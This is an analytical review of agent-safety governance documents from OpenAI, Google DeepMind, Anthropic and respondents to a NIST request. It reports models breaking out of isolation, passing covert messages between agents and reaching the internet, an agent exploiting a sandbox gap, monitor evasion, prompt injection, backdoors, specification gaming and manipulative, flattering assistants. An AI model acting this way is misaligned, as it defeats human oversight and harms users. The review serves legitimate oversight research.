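Legibility means that the user can see what an agent is doing and why. The deployer should give the user a record of the agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out as it works. Reviewing this record slows the agent down less than approving each action does, but the review happens after the agent has acted, so it suits actions that the user can reverse. The chain of thought is imperfect evidence because models do not always rely on the reasoning they write down, and an explanation generated after the action will probably be made up. An agent may also produce thousands of words for each action, more than most users will read.

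In automatic monitoring, the deployer or the user has a second AI system check the agent's reasoning and actions against what the user wanted. If the monitor is the same model as the agent, it may double the computing cost, and competition on price will tempt deployers to spend less on it. A smaller model costs less but may miss the misbehaviour of a more capable one. A prompt injection that hijacks the agent can also hijack the monitor when it reads the same text, and then nobody learns of the attack. Monitoring also creates a privacy risk, because someone has to keep and examine records of what users do.

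Attributability is for cases in which neither the user nor the deployer will prevent the harm, for example because the user is a criminal. Each agent would carry an identifier linking it to the person or company behind it. Third parties, such as a bank, could demand the identifier before dealing with the agent. Shavit and colleagues leave open who would run such a system, but ask whether the bodies that certify websites could serve as a model. Criminals would have strong incentives to forge identifiers. An identifier also would not help the victim of a hacker who used an agent to prepare an attack, because the victim would have had no chance to check it.

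Interruptibility is the ability to turn an agent off. The deployer should make sure that the user can always stop the agent and any other agents it has started. The company that owns the chips should be able to stop it too, in case the user cannot or will not. Stopping an agent halfway through a task can cause problems. An agent arranging a meeting of five people may have invited only two when the user stops it, so it should prepare a message to warn those two. Such fallbacks become harder to prepare as tasks become more complex, and carrying one out may require another agent. Shavit and colleagues also foresee agents that nobody can turn off, either because too much depends on them or because they have copied themselves to computers beyond their owners' reach.

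### Effects beyond the seven practices

Some effects arise only when many organisations use agents, and Shavit and colleagues expect the seven practices to address them only in part. In an adoption race, for example, a software company might stop checking the code its agents write because it thinks a competitor has stopped, and eventually every company's code could contain security flaws that none of them wanted. Agents that adapt to unexpected conditions could also displace workers, because they can do work too varied for earlier software. But they might help workers learn new jobs or give small firms access to rare expertise, so the overall effect on employment is uncertain.

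Agents may also shift the balance between offence and defence. Human staff can respond to cyberattacks partly because the number of human attackers limits the number of attacks. Computer systems become less secure if agents automate attack before defence, and more secure if defence is automated first.

Correlated failures occur when many agents break at once, often because developers trained them on similar data. Suppose a lender's loan-approval chatbot fails 1% of the time and the lender employs just enough people to handle those cases. A fault that stops every copy of the chatbot would give those people a hundred times their usual work, and lending would halt. Because such a fault is rare, an employee who worries about it will struggle to justify the cost of extra staff.

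Shavit and colleagues state that their practices cannot fully deal with the risks of 2023 systems, let alone catastrophic risks from advanced AI. None of the practices protects an agent against hijacking by attackers, although the researchers expected this to be a significant challenge. They also say little about how to train a model to follow its user's goals, because methods were changing too quickly for any to count as best practice. OpenAI's 2026 documents focus largely on these omissions.

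### A framework for regulators

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers risks of severe harm, including the risk that a model materially contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. OpenAI (2026) published it on 28 May to explain how the company complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The company's own policy on severe risks remains its *Preparedness Framework*, under which the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of company leaders, recommends safeguards. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the group's advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

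OpenAI's May framework covers four risks: cyberattacks, weapons such as biological ones, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The last, in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model, has most to do with agents. OpenAI divides it into three tiers of capability. A model in the lowest tier deceives people only in narrow, heavily prompted tests. A model in the middle tier works about as well as a human expert on long tasks and can reliably evade detection, even by a monitor that reads its chain of thought. A model in the top tier outperforms the best experts, and monitoring can no longer rule out that it is escaping human control. The middle tier would already undermine OpenAI's 2023 practices for legibility and monitoring. OpenAI calls most of this scale exploratory.

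If the remaining risk of a model exceeds an acceptable level, OpenAI does not deploy it without further safeguards. The company decides what is acceptable through a "holistic judgment" of the evidence, so an outsider could not apply the rule mechanically. The framework covers models that OpenAI has released, but it covers models used inside the company only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model evading its overseers, and that risk materialised within six weeks.

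### The July breach and the autumn pause

The attack on Hugging Face that Anderson cites took place in July 2026, when OpenAI's models broke out of their isolation during a test of their hacking ability. The models also compromised part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. According to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the agents wrote files to an internal service that stores software components, used those files to pass messages between agents that should have been separate, and reached the internet through the same service.

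OpenAI had trained these models, deployed them and given them their task, so it held all three of the roles in its 2023 paper and could not share the blame with other parties, as in the plane ticket example. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not seem to have known about the message board, and that it had closely monitored only its "highest risk workloads". Keeping a close watch on agents' logs is a familiar precaution, which Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, described to Fortune as "101 of agent monitoring".

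OpenAI announced its first response on 18 August. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold. The reasons were the breach and early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability. At that level, the Preparedness Framework requires safeguards during development even if the company has no plans to release the model.

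In the same announcement, OpenAI required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which sufficiently capable models use tools. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text a model produces at each step, and pass suspicious cases to AI investigators that use more computing. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the activity it monitors, well below the doubling that Shavit and colleagues had feared. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

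On 20 September, a month after OpenAI set its 30-minute limit, an agent in training exploited a gap in its sandbox's network filtering to send questions to an outside chatbot. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* that an alert fired about 12 minutes after the first successful query and that a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert.

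According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated, then blocked the route in two independent layers. It also abandoned training the model involved. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a frontier (most capable) model. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, a full argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI describes that standard as an aspiration.

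### From open questions to company rules

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, covers models from research through staff use to public release. A model must pass a safety review before moving from one stage to the next, according to 日本時事新聞. In research, OpenAI relies mainly on containment and monitoring because it does not think training a model to behave well can yet prevent harm by itself. It gives three reasons for being strict at this stage: the models have not finished their safety training, researchers sometimes run them in far larger groups than customers do (10,000 agents worked on one mathematical problem), and training involves huge numbers of actions that nobody reviews one by one.

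Doubts about sandboxes in 2023 have led to the most detailed rules. Frontier models now train without internet access, behind a sandbox that restricts their permissions, a virtual machine that separates their work from the underlying computer, and a boundary around the whole network. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out. Because the barriers are nested, a model that escapes one does not necessarily reach the internet, which partly answers the question of how to test a sandbox safely. These tests can find only the weaknesses that the attacking models can exploit, and the next model may be better at finding weaknesses.

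OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system for interrupting research jobs. It halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop the job, and also if Control Room itself fails. According to the news report, the halt takes place in the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a researcher forgot to write a stop function. Control Room does not finish or undo what the agent has half done, so the problem of the two invited guests remains. It also covers only OpenAI's research systems. Some US lawmakers want to make such switches compulsory for AI companies, but experts doubt that a switch is enough, Stan reports, because large models run in data centres around the world and a company may not control all of them.

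Risk changes most when a model leaves the sandbox and OpenAI's own staff begin to use it. It can then reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. Employees who use Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, must generally turn on a feature that identifies potentially dangerous actions and sends them to the employee for approval. This is one answer to the 2023 question of which actions need a person's approval, and it should reduce approval fatigue if it selects the right actions. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for customers, in which users set rules for always-on agents and a separate check takes place before an agent acts. Yet OpenAI has warned that checking individual actions is no longer enough for models that work alone for hours or weeks, because a series of acceptable steps may serve an unacceptable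 purpose.

Most of the public evidence on whether these rules work comes from OpenAI. The outside research groups METR and Redwood Research published reports on the July breach. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as assessors who would examine OpenAI's safeguards, monitoring and model alignment from inside the company.

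No company can settle the questions raised in 2023 about how to identify agents and who should pay for the harm they cause, because the answers would have to bind its competitors, its customers and the courts. On security, OpenAI now asks governments to impose duties on developers, deployers and users, and also on the "inference providers" that host and run models. Shavit and colleagues had mentioned a similar party only briefly, as the owner of the chips who could turn an agent off.

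## Google DeepMind's ethics of advanced AI assistants

In April 2024, four months after OpenAI's white paper, Gabriel and colleagues published a study of how AI assistants might affect their users and everyone else. Shavit and colleagues had mainly asked how to keep agents safe and who should be responsible for them. Gabriel and colleagues also asked whom an assistant should serve. They had little direct evidence, because assistants built on large general-purpose models, such as Microsoft's Copilot, had appeared only in the second half of 2023, and few researchers had studied how people lived with them. They therefore combined findings on older technologies with conjecture about newer ones, since waiting for certainty would probably leave it too late to change the outcome. They conceded that a group made up mainly of experts would have blind spots, and that experiments and the involvement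 of affected people could correct some of these.

### What counts as an assistant

Gabriel and colleagues define an assistant as an artificial agent that communicates in ordinary language and whose function is to plan and carry out actions for a user, in one or more domains, as the user expects. If a user wants a restaurant table, for example, the assistant may choose the steps for booking one, but it should not set its own goals.

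The definition depends on what the designers intend the system to do, even if the system fails to do it. An assistant that sends an email its user would never have approved is still an assistant, though a malfunctioning one. A definition based on ability would exclude it, along with many of the cases that matter for safety. The definition also has no moral criterion, so an assistant that manipulates people still counts as an assistant.

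The language requirement makes this class narrower than Chan and colleagues' class, since it excludes recommender systems and the software that steers self-driving cars. Gabriel and colleagues include the requirement because conversation makes the technology social, and several of the harms they describe depend on that. They do not grade assistants by how agentic they are, though Gabriel did so a year later with Kasirzadeh.

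### Four parties and eight failures

Gabriel and colleagues describe alignment as a relation among four parties: the assistant, the user, the developer and society, which includes people who never use the technology. Other researchers often discuss it as a relation between one AI system and one person or group. In the four-party account, an assistant can follow its user's wishes perfectly and still be misaligned, because the user may want something that harms others. Developers also have their own aims, such as profit, which do not always match what is good for users.

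On this account, an assistant is misaligned if it disproportionately favours one party at another's expense, which can happen in six ways, or if it harms the user or society without benefiting anyone. Gabriel and colleagues give the example of a user who thinks of an assistant as a trusted friend that books holidays to suit her, when the developer has designed it to prefer airlines and hotels that have paid for privileged access. The table lists this case with hypothetical examples of the other seven failures.

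| Who gains | Who loses | What a holiday assistant might do |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | User | Talks her out of a complicated trip because a simple one is easier to complete |
| Assistant | Society | Wins her agreement with a false rumour about a rival resort, which she then spreads |
| User | Society | Reserves rooms in ten hotels to keep her options open and cancels nine at the last minute |
| Developer | User | Prefers airlines and hotels that have paid the developer |
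| Developer | Society | Buys scarce train seats in bulk so that the developer can resell them at a higher price |
| Society | User | Refuses lawful trips because of an excessively broad national security rule |
| Nobody | User | Books the wrong dates and loses her deposit |
| Nobody | Society | Leaves the guesthouses of one district out of its results because of faulty data |

Gabriel and colleagues deliberately omit two combinations. Strong privacy protection might favour the user by withholding valuable data from the developer, but they regard that as a commercial problem and not necessarily an ethical one. A user might also frustrate the assistant's own goals, but they see no moral problem there because they assume that assistants of this kind have no moral standing.

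The word "disproportionately" matters because every assistant favours its user to some degree, and a developer may reasonably earn money from bookings. Gabriel and colleagues doubt that anybody can settle such conflicts just by adding up benefits and harms, because the benefits are of different kinds, the effects unfold over long periods, and some claims, such as those to privacy, are rights that a larger benefit to somebody else does not override. They want society to set the limits through a fair process, for example by asking representative groups of citizens to deliberate. Until such a process exists, developers largely decide, and Gabriel and colleagues note that the principles used in training often come from decisions made in private.

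*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* makes a similar criticism of an influential formula from Anthropic researchers, that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. The paper describes the formula as a useful start that has worked well for chatbots but gives no guidance on what to do when helping one person harms another, as in the gym case.

### Harms between a person and an assistant

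Gabriel and colleagues distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion, which gives a person reasons. Manipulation typically bypasses the person's reasoning, for instance by exploiting a bias or withholding a fact. A fitness assistant trained to keep users engaged might leave out the risks of excessive exercise and play on a user's worries about her body until she injures herself. This can happen without anyone at the company intending it, because the training objective rewards whatever keeps her exercising. An explanation from the assistant protects her only if it is complete, because the assistant could truthfully state that it aims to improve her health and omit that it also aims to hold her attention.

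Assistants that seem human can influence people more easily. A realistic voice, a name, a memory of earlier conversations or a remark such as "I missed you" can lead people to treat an assistant as a companion even when they know it is software. Some then tell it things they would otherwise tell only a close friend or partner, and a company ends up with that private information. Others feel guilty when they neglect it. Gabriel and colleagues recommend that assistants always identify themselves as AI and never claim to have feelings. They would still keep some human-like features, such as a friendly manner that might encourage a child to work on calculus with an AI tutor without giving the child false beliefs about it.

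Users can misplace two kinds of trust in an assistant. Competence trust is the belief that the assistant can do the job, and alignment trust is the belief that the assistant or its developer has the right motives. The holiday customer may be right to trust the assistant's competence but wrong to trust its alignment, since it can book her trip well while serving someone else's interests. She cannot easily find this out because only the developer knows what the system optimizes for. Since better design cannot solve this problem alone, Gabriel and colleagues also want developers to publish evidence of how their assistants work and outside bodies to check it. They cite a review of experiments in which people's trust in virtual assistants started high and fell with use, whereas trust in robots started low and rose. New users of an assistant may therefore be the most likely to trust it too much,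 although most of these experiments took place in controlled settings.

Dependence can be emotional or material. An emotionally dependent user finds it hard to leave, and the relationship is one-sided because the user's disappointment or anger has no effect on an assistant without feelings. An assistant that always agrees with its user may also make human relationships seem too much trouble. Material dependence arises when leaving would cause the user practical difficulties. For example, a visually impaired person might decide not to join a support programme because an assistant already helps them find their way around a city. If the developer then withdraws the product, the user has neither the programme nor the assistant. Gabriel and colleagues suggest that a developer whose product meets such needs takes on duties similar to a doctor's or therapist's duty of care, including reducing the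 harm if the service ends.

AI assistants pose a privacy risk because they need personal information to be useful and pass some of it on when they deal with businesses or other assistants. Whether a disclosure is acceptable depends on the context. A hotel may need to know that a guest uses a wheelchair, but it doesn't need to know her diagnosis. People have norms for such situations, but norms for what one assistant may tell another have yet to develop.

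### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The concern about flattery has the most support from later research. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, contact with a flattering model left people more convinced that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to repair it. Yet they rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again. A developer that trains on user ratings will therefore tend to reward this harmful behaviour. OpenAI ran into this problem in April 2025, when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering. The company said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback.

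The evidence on emotional dependence is weaker. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports on a study of 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people. But the participants chose how long to use it, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use. The effects of withdrawing a product were clearer when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, at the launch of GPT-5. Some users protested that they had lost a companion, and OpenAI soon restored the model for paying customers. When OpenAI retired it again in February 2026, it gave about two weeks' notice.

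All of this evidence concerns conversation, so it is little help in judging whether people become more attached to an assistant, or trust it more, once it also manages their calendar and spends their money.

### Harms across society

Some harms appear only when many people have assistants. If every assistant held tables at several restaurants to keep its user's options open, the restaurants would look full and everybody would find it harder to book. Gabriel and colleagues call this a collective action problem, in which each assistant does its best for its own user and all the users end up worse off. Hammond and colleagues later described this and other failures between agents in more detail. Gabriel and colleagues put more emphasis on the possible gains, since assistants could search far more potential agreements than human negotiators can and find one that suits both sides.

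Unequal access takes three forms. Some people may have no assistant because they cannot afford one or lack a good network connection. Others may have one that works less well for people like them. A third group may be forced to use a bad one, for example because a government office offers no other way to apply for a benefit. Cheaper assistants would help the first group, but could make things worse for the third if more offices relied on them.

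Assistants can spread misinformation even if nobody intends it. Users who have come to trust an assistant may stop checking its claims, and an assistant that adapts to its user's expectations may repeat the user's political views back to them. Propagandists could also use assistants to write messages tailored to each recipient. Gabriel and colleagues found only limited evidence that assistants would reduce the total number of jobs, but thought it plausible that a more productive worker would take over tasks that had previously required several people.

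Developers would miss most of these harms if they tested only the model. Gabriel and colleagues call this the "evaluation gap" and propose also testing how people and assistants interact and how assistants affect society, including effects that arise when many assistants interact.

Google DeepMind has since put money into part of this work. In June 2026 it announced a fund of up to $10 million for research on the safety of interacting agents, according to Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026). Its partners are the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the UK government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, with support from Google's charitable arm. The call has four priorities:

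- realistic test environments, such as virtual marketplaces;
- the study of how groups of agents acquire new abilities or become unstable;
- stress tests of the systems by which agents establish identity, reputation and commitments;
- methods for monitoring large populations of agents and limiting the harm they do.

Most groups of agents today work for a single company or person, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, but agents that belong to different parties are starting to interact on shared systems. No single company controls such a system or bears all the losses when it fails. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* states that the funders expect market forces to solve only some of the resulting problems. Grants run up to $300,000 or $1 million, depending on the tier, according to the University at Albany's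 *Schmidt Sciences and Others*, so the fund would pay for ten of the largest projects. Applications closed in August, and the funders planned to announce the awards in the autumn. None of the fund's four priorities covers manipulation, attachment or dependence, so it does not address the gap in testing how people and assistants interact.

### The same company on security

Security engineers at Google, which owns DeepMind, describe agents quite differently. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) identifies rogue actions and sensitive data disclosure as the two main risks. Rogue actions are unintended, harmful or against policy. Sensitive data disclosure is the release of private information to someone who should not have it.

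Prompt injection can cause both, because current language models do not strictly separate the instructions they should follow from the other text they read. A malicious instruction stored in the agent's memory may affect later, unrelated tasks. Rogue actions also occur without an attacker. An agent told to "email Mike about the project update" may choose the wrong Mike, and one that misreads the buttons on a complicated website may buy something by accident. In either case, the possible damage grows with the agent's powers.

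Díaz and colleagues recommend two layers of defence, fixed rules in ordinary software and the judgement of an AI model, because neither is enough on its own. Fixed rules are predictable but cannot judge context and may block useful work, while a model can judge context but attackers can deceive it. The approach has three principles: an agent should have clearly identified human controllers, its powers should be limited, and people should be able to observe its actions and plans. The limit on powers goes further than the usual form of least privilege, since an agent's permissions should change with the task. An agent helping with a short story, for example, should be unable to delete files, even if it may do so at other times. In a summary of the paper, Díaz and Olive (2025) call the framework "aspirational", so it is not evidence that Google's products already meet these principles.

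*AI Agent Traps*, which Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in March 2026, deals with attackers who manipulate an agent's environment. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six traps that can easily hijack autonomous AI*, the paper sorts the attacks into six categories by target: the agent's perception, reasoning, memory, actions, dealings with other agents, and human supervisor. The researchers compare the problem to that of a self-driving car, which must recognise tampered traffic signs. Franklin says that every category has documented proof-of-concept attacks. These demonstrations show that an attack is possible, but not how often it would succeed against agents in ordinary use.

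The clearest contrast with the 2024 study is in the definition of "alignment". Díaz and colleagues consider an agent aligned if its actions reasonably match what the user intends. Their definition omits the developer and society, which the 2024 study included. The only threats they consider are attackers and the agent's own mistakes, and the company appears only as the builder of the defences. A security team using this paper would try to prevent a fake hotel website from stealing the holiday customer's card details. It would have no particular reason to object if the assistant preferred hotels that had paid the company, because the system would be working as designed.

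The documents also treat the user differently. Díaz and colleagues want a person to confirm any critical or irreversible action, so they rely on the user's judgement as a safeguard. Gabriel and colleagues worry that the assistant may already have weakened that judgement. A customer who regards the assistant as a friend will probably confirm the booking at the sponsored hotel. *AI Agent Traps* is closer to this view because it treats the supervisor as a possible target, but the danger it describes comes from an outside attacker.

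These differences come more from each document's purpose than from disagreement among staff. Franklin also co-wrote the 2024 chapter on influence, and the ethics study does cover prompt injection and other attacks. It covers them briefly, as one topic among many, whereas the security paper covers them at each stage of an agent's operation.

### Whether a product team can use it

A team that must release an assistant next month may find the ethics study too broad to help much. It covers topics from theories of well-being to carbon emissions, and many of its recommendations are to "consider" a measure or do more research. Its advice on human-like features is to be cautious and decide case by case. Some measures also have drawbacks that the team must weigh for itself. For example, restricting an assistant's memory makes false familiarity less likely but also makes the assistant less useful.

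The best defence of the paper is that a team needs this kind of study before it needs a checklist. Gabriel and colleagues present their measures against undue influence as general considerations from which others can write detailed policies. Their list of eight failures can help a team decide what to examine. For the holiday assistant, a team using the list would ask who pays for a hotel's place in the results, which a security review of the payment system would not cover. Several recommendations are also specific enough to check before release. For example, a team can check whether the assistant identifies itself as AI, whether the developer has tested for emotional dependence, and what will happen to dependent users if the service closes.

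Narrower documents can also lack detailed guidance. *Google’s approach to AI Agents*, a review on the Shostack + Friends Blog by specialists in analysing security threats, describes the paper by Díaz and colleagues as a high-level threat model and remarks on how generic its outline is. Engineers using either document would have to fill in the details of their own product.

The reply is less convincing on proportion. The study can help a team recognise that sponsored results favour the developer over the user, but not work out how much favouritism is too much. Gabriel and colleagues leave that to public deliberation, but a team with a release date will usually have to decide before any has taken place.

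## Anthropic's agent principles and developers' advice to the US government

Google DeepMind's ethics study leaves product teams to decide how much an assistant should do without asking. Anthropic has published the principles it uses for such decisions, some of the product settings that followed from them, and data on how people use those settings. It drew on that data in March 2026, when it and many other developers answered the same list of questions from the US government about how to secure agents.

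### Five principles and two risks

Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (2025) lists five principles and gives examples of what can go wrong under each:

- Human control: an agent that manages expenses finds that the company overspends on software subscriptions. A person should approve before it cancels any.
- Transparency: an agent told to reduce customer losses starts writing to the facilities team about office layouts. Its user will be baffled unless it explains that customers whose sales staff sit in a noisy open-plan area leave more often.
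- Alignment with human values and expectations: an agent told to organise files deletes what look like duplicates and rebuilds the whole folder structure.
- Privacy: an agent learns of a confidential decision while helping one department and mentions it to another.
- Security: an attacker uses prompt injection, or a flaw in one of the agent's tools, to turn the agent against its user.

Anthropic concedes that it cannot yet reliably measure whether an agent's values match people's, and says that control and transparency are particularly important until it can. The framework therefore depends heavily on how closely people watch agents for problems that training misses.

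In its April 2026 follow-up, Anthropic puts two risks first, misread intent and prompt injection, and expects both to grow as businesses trust agents with more. An agent that is unsure what its user wants can ask, so Anthropic places Claude in ambiguous situations during training and rewards it for pausing. Asking helps little against prompt injection, because an agent that mistakes an attacker's instruction for a legitimate one may not realise it should ask. To counter these attacks, Anthropic trains the model to recognise them, monitors live traffic and has outside testers attack its systems, but says that even together these measures do not guarantee protection.

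Anthropic wants safeguards in all four parts of an agent: the model, the harness, the tools and the environment. In its answer to the government, Anthropic (2026) argues that most security testing focuses on the model, although the harness and the environment determine how much damage a failure can do. The same successful prompt injection may do little harm in a sealed environment but a lot where the model can reach every file and a store of passwords.

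### From principle to product setting

Anthropic first made human control a product setting in Claude Code, its programming agent. By default, the agent can read files in the folder where the user starts it, but it must ask the user before it changes code or systems. Users can grant lasting permission for routine tasks.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that approval fatigue appeared within weeks of the launch. Users approved roughly 93% of the agent's requests, and Anthropic says they paid less attention to each one as the number grew. That rate alone does not prove inattention, since most of the requests may have deserved approval. A count of the harmful requests that users approved would be better evidence.

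Anthropic's first remedy was to have Claude Code ask for permission less often. It put the agent in a sandbox that lets it write inside the user's workspace but blocks network access by default. Because the agent could do less damage there, it needed permission for fewer actions, and requests fell by 84%. A later feature, auto mode, approves safer actions without asking the user. It catches about 83% of the actions in which the agent goes beyond its task.

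In Plan Mode, Claude reads the code, asks questions and presents a plan, which the user can edit or reject before the agent changes any file. Anthropic finds that users generally prefer to judge the overall strategy rather than each step. But a plan helps only if it is short enough to read, and it cannot cover what the agent has yet to discover. The expenses agent, for example, learned of the nightly hotel cap only after it had begun submitting claims. Anthropic therefore describes plan review as a supplement to approving individual actions.

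The same principle led to a different design for Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work. Programmers can usually tell what a command to delete files will do, but many office workers cannot, so their approval would be a weak safeguard. Anthropic therefore runs the code that Cowork writes in a virtual machine that can reach only the folders the user has selected. Users still control what the agent can see without having to judge commands.

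### How people supervise an agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on two sets of data from late 2025 and early 2026: complete Claude Code sessions, and a sample of 998,481 tool calls by agents that other companies had built on Claude. A tool call is a single use of a tool, such as running code or sending a message.

The median turn, measured from when Claude starts working to when it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th-percentile turn grew from under 25 minutes in early October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases, which suggests that users were also giving Claude more ambitious tasks or trusting it more.

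| Measure | Newer users or simplest tasks | Experienced users or complex tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user lets every action through automatically | About 20% (under 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns in which the user interrupts Claude | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |
| Turns in which Claude asks for clarification | Less than half the rate on the most complex tasks | 16.4% |
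| Other companies' tool calls that show some human involvement | 87% | 67% |

Experienced users thus approve fewer actions individually but interrupt more often. Anthropic concludes that they still supervise the agent, but now do so by watching the work and stepping in rather than by approving each step. The reasons for the interruptions only partly support this. In 32% of cases users supplied missing technical context or a correction, which is ordinary supervision. In 17% Claude was slow, had stalled or was doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

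Other explanations are possible. Anthropic mentions that experienced users may take on harder tasks, and that new users see more approval requests because of Claude Code's default settings. People who reach 750 sessions also chose to keep using the product, and may have trusted it more from the start. Even among experienced users, about 91% of turns pass without an interruption, and the data cannot show whether anyone was watching.

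Claude's own pauses are a second check. It most often paused to offer a choice between approaches (35% of pauses), while 11% of pauses were to get approval before acting. As tasks get harder, the rate of these pauses rises faster than the rate of human interruptions, so Claude seems to have some ability to recognise when it is unsure. Anthropic cautions that Claude may still stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

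Agents built by other companies looked fairly safe on average. About 80% of their tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, and 73% seemed to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8% seemed irreversible, though in a sample of this size that is still about 8,000 actions.

### The limits of one company's data

Anthropic argues for more research on agents in use because usage data can correct wrong guesses about behaviour. For example, a designer who wrongly assumed that people interrupt an agent less as they come to trust it would neglect the stop button. Anthropic also urges other companies to publish their own findings.

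The data are much weaker evidence about safety, because they record how people supervised agents, not how much harm that supervision prevented. Claude also classified the data and sometimes detected human involvement where there was none, so the true shares are probably lower than 73% and 80%. Anthropic could not always tell a real action from a test. It also could not link other companies' tool calls into sessions, so it would have missed a harmful plan made of harmless-looking steps, like the espionage campaign that a hacking group divided among several Claude agents.

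Almost half of the tool calls were for software engineering, where a user can run the code to see whether it works. Checking a contract that an agent wrote may take a lawyer nearly as long as writing one, so lawyers may never come to supervise agents as programmers do. Anthropic has since studied about 400,000 sessions from about 235,000 people, but these were again all Claude Code sessions.

Anthropic draws two conclusions that go beyond its data. The first is that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Anthropic cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, and notes that even very long turns in Claude Code last well under an hour. It concedes that the two figures measure different things. METR's estimate also assumes a 50% success rate, and a user who would lose a day's work to a failure has good reason to give a model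 less autonomy.

Anthropic also concludes that governments should not require a person to approve every action, since this would slow people down without necessarily making them safer. The high approval rate and the habits of experienced users make this plausible. But Anthropic did not compare accident rates under different forms of supervision, and its figures are also consistent with requiring approval for payments alone.

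### The government's questions

NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) appeared on 8 January, with answers due by 9 March. It came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that tests AI models and works on standards for them. CAISI asked about agents that can make lasting changes outside themselves, and left out ordinary chatbots and the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks. It named three kinds of risk:

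- attacks through data, such as prompt injection or the poisoning of training data;
- models in which somebody has deliberately planted a backdoor;
- models that nobody has tampered with but that still threaten security, for example through specification gaming.

The questions fell into five groups: threats, protective practices, ways to assess an agent's security, limits on where agents run, and wider matters such as research and the role of government. NIST said the answers would inform voluntary guidelines.

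Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) counted more than 80 substantive comments to CAISI in their review *Securing AI Agent Systems*, written for the Technology Policy Institute, a research group in Washington. OpenAI addressed all nine questions that CAISI had marked as priorities for respondents short of time, while Google dealt mainly with threats and practices. Anthropic answered four of the nine and did not answer those on monitoring agents and undoing their actions.

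The focus on security also shaped the answers CAISI received. Microsoft's *Taxonomy of Failure Modes in Agentic AI Systems* (2025) divides agent failures into security and safety failures, and a consultation on security naturally draws more comment on security failures. Dependence on an assistant, for instance, was mostly outside the scope of these answers.

### What the answers say can go wrong

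Respondents stressed prompt injection more than any other threat, and many doubted that better training alone would stop it. Wallsten and Oh Lam report that Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine and a web browser with a built-in agent, was among those asking for at least one fixed rule enforced outside the model. Two research groups cited attacks that adapt to a model's defences and get past them more than 90% of the time.

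*Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Perplexity's response, explains why older protections fit agents badly. Web browsers keep websites apart and largely let the user decide when information should pass between them. An agent now makes many of those decisions, and much faster. Office computers likewise give staff wide access on the assumption that most people mean well, fear being caught and can do only limited damage in an hour.

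Anthropic adds two threats that can outlast the original attack. An attacker may plant false information that an agent saves to its memory, and the agent may act on it long after any scan of the source. A tool that runs on another company's servers may be harmless when the user approves it but change later. Anthropic says the threats it describes come from its own research and testing, not from observed incidents.

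The Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported body whose members develop the most capable models, names four concerns in its *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026). The first two, rogue actions and the disclosure of sensitive data, are also the two main risks in Google's security paper. The other two are tampering with a model during training, which can plant behaviour that stays dormant until a trigger appears, and unsafe configuration, such as connecting an agent to systems without proper authentication.

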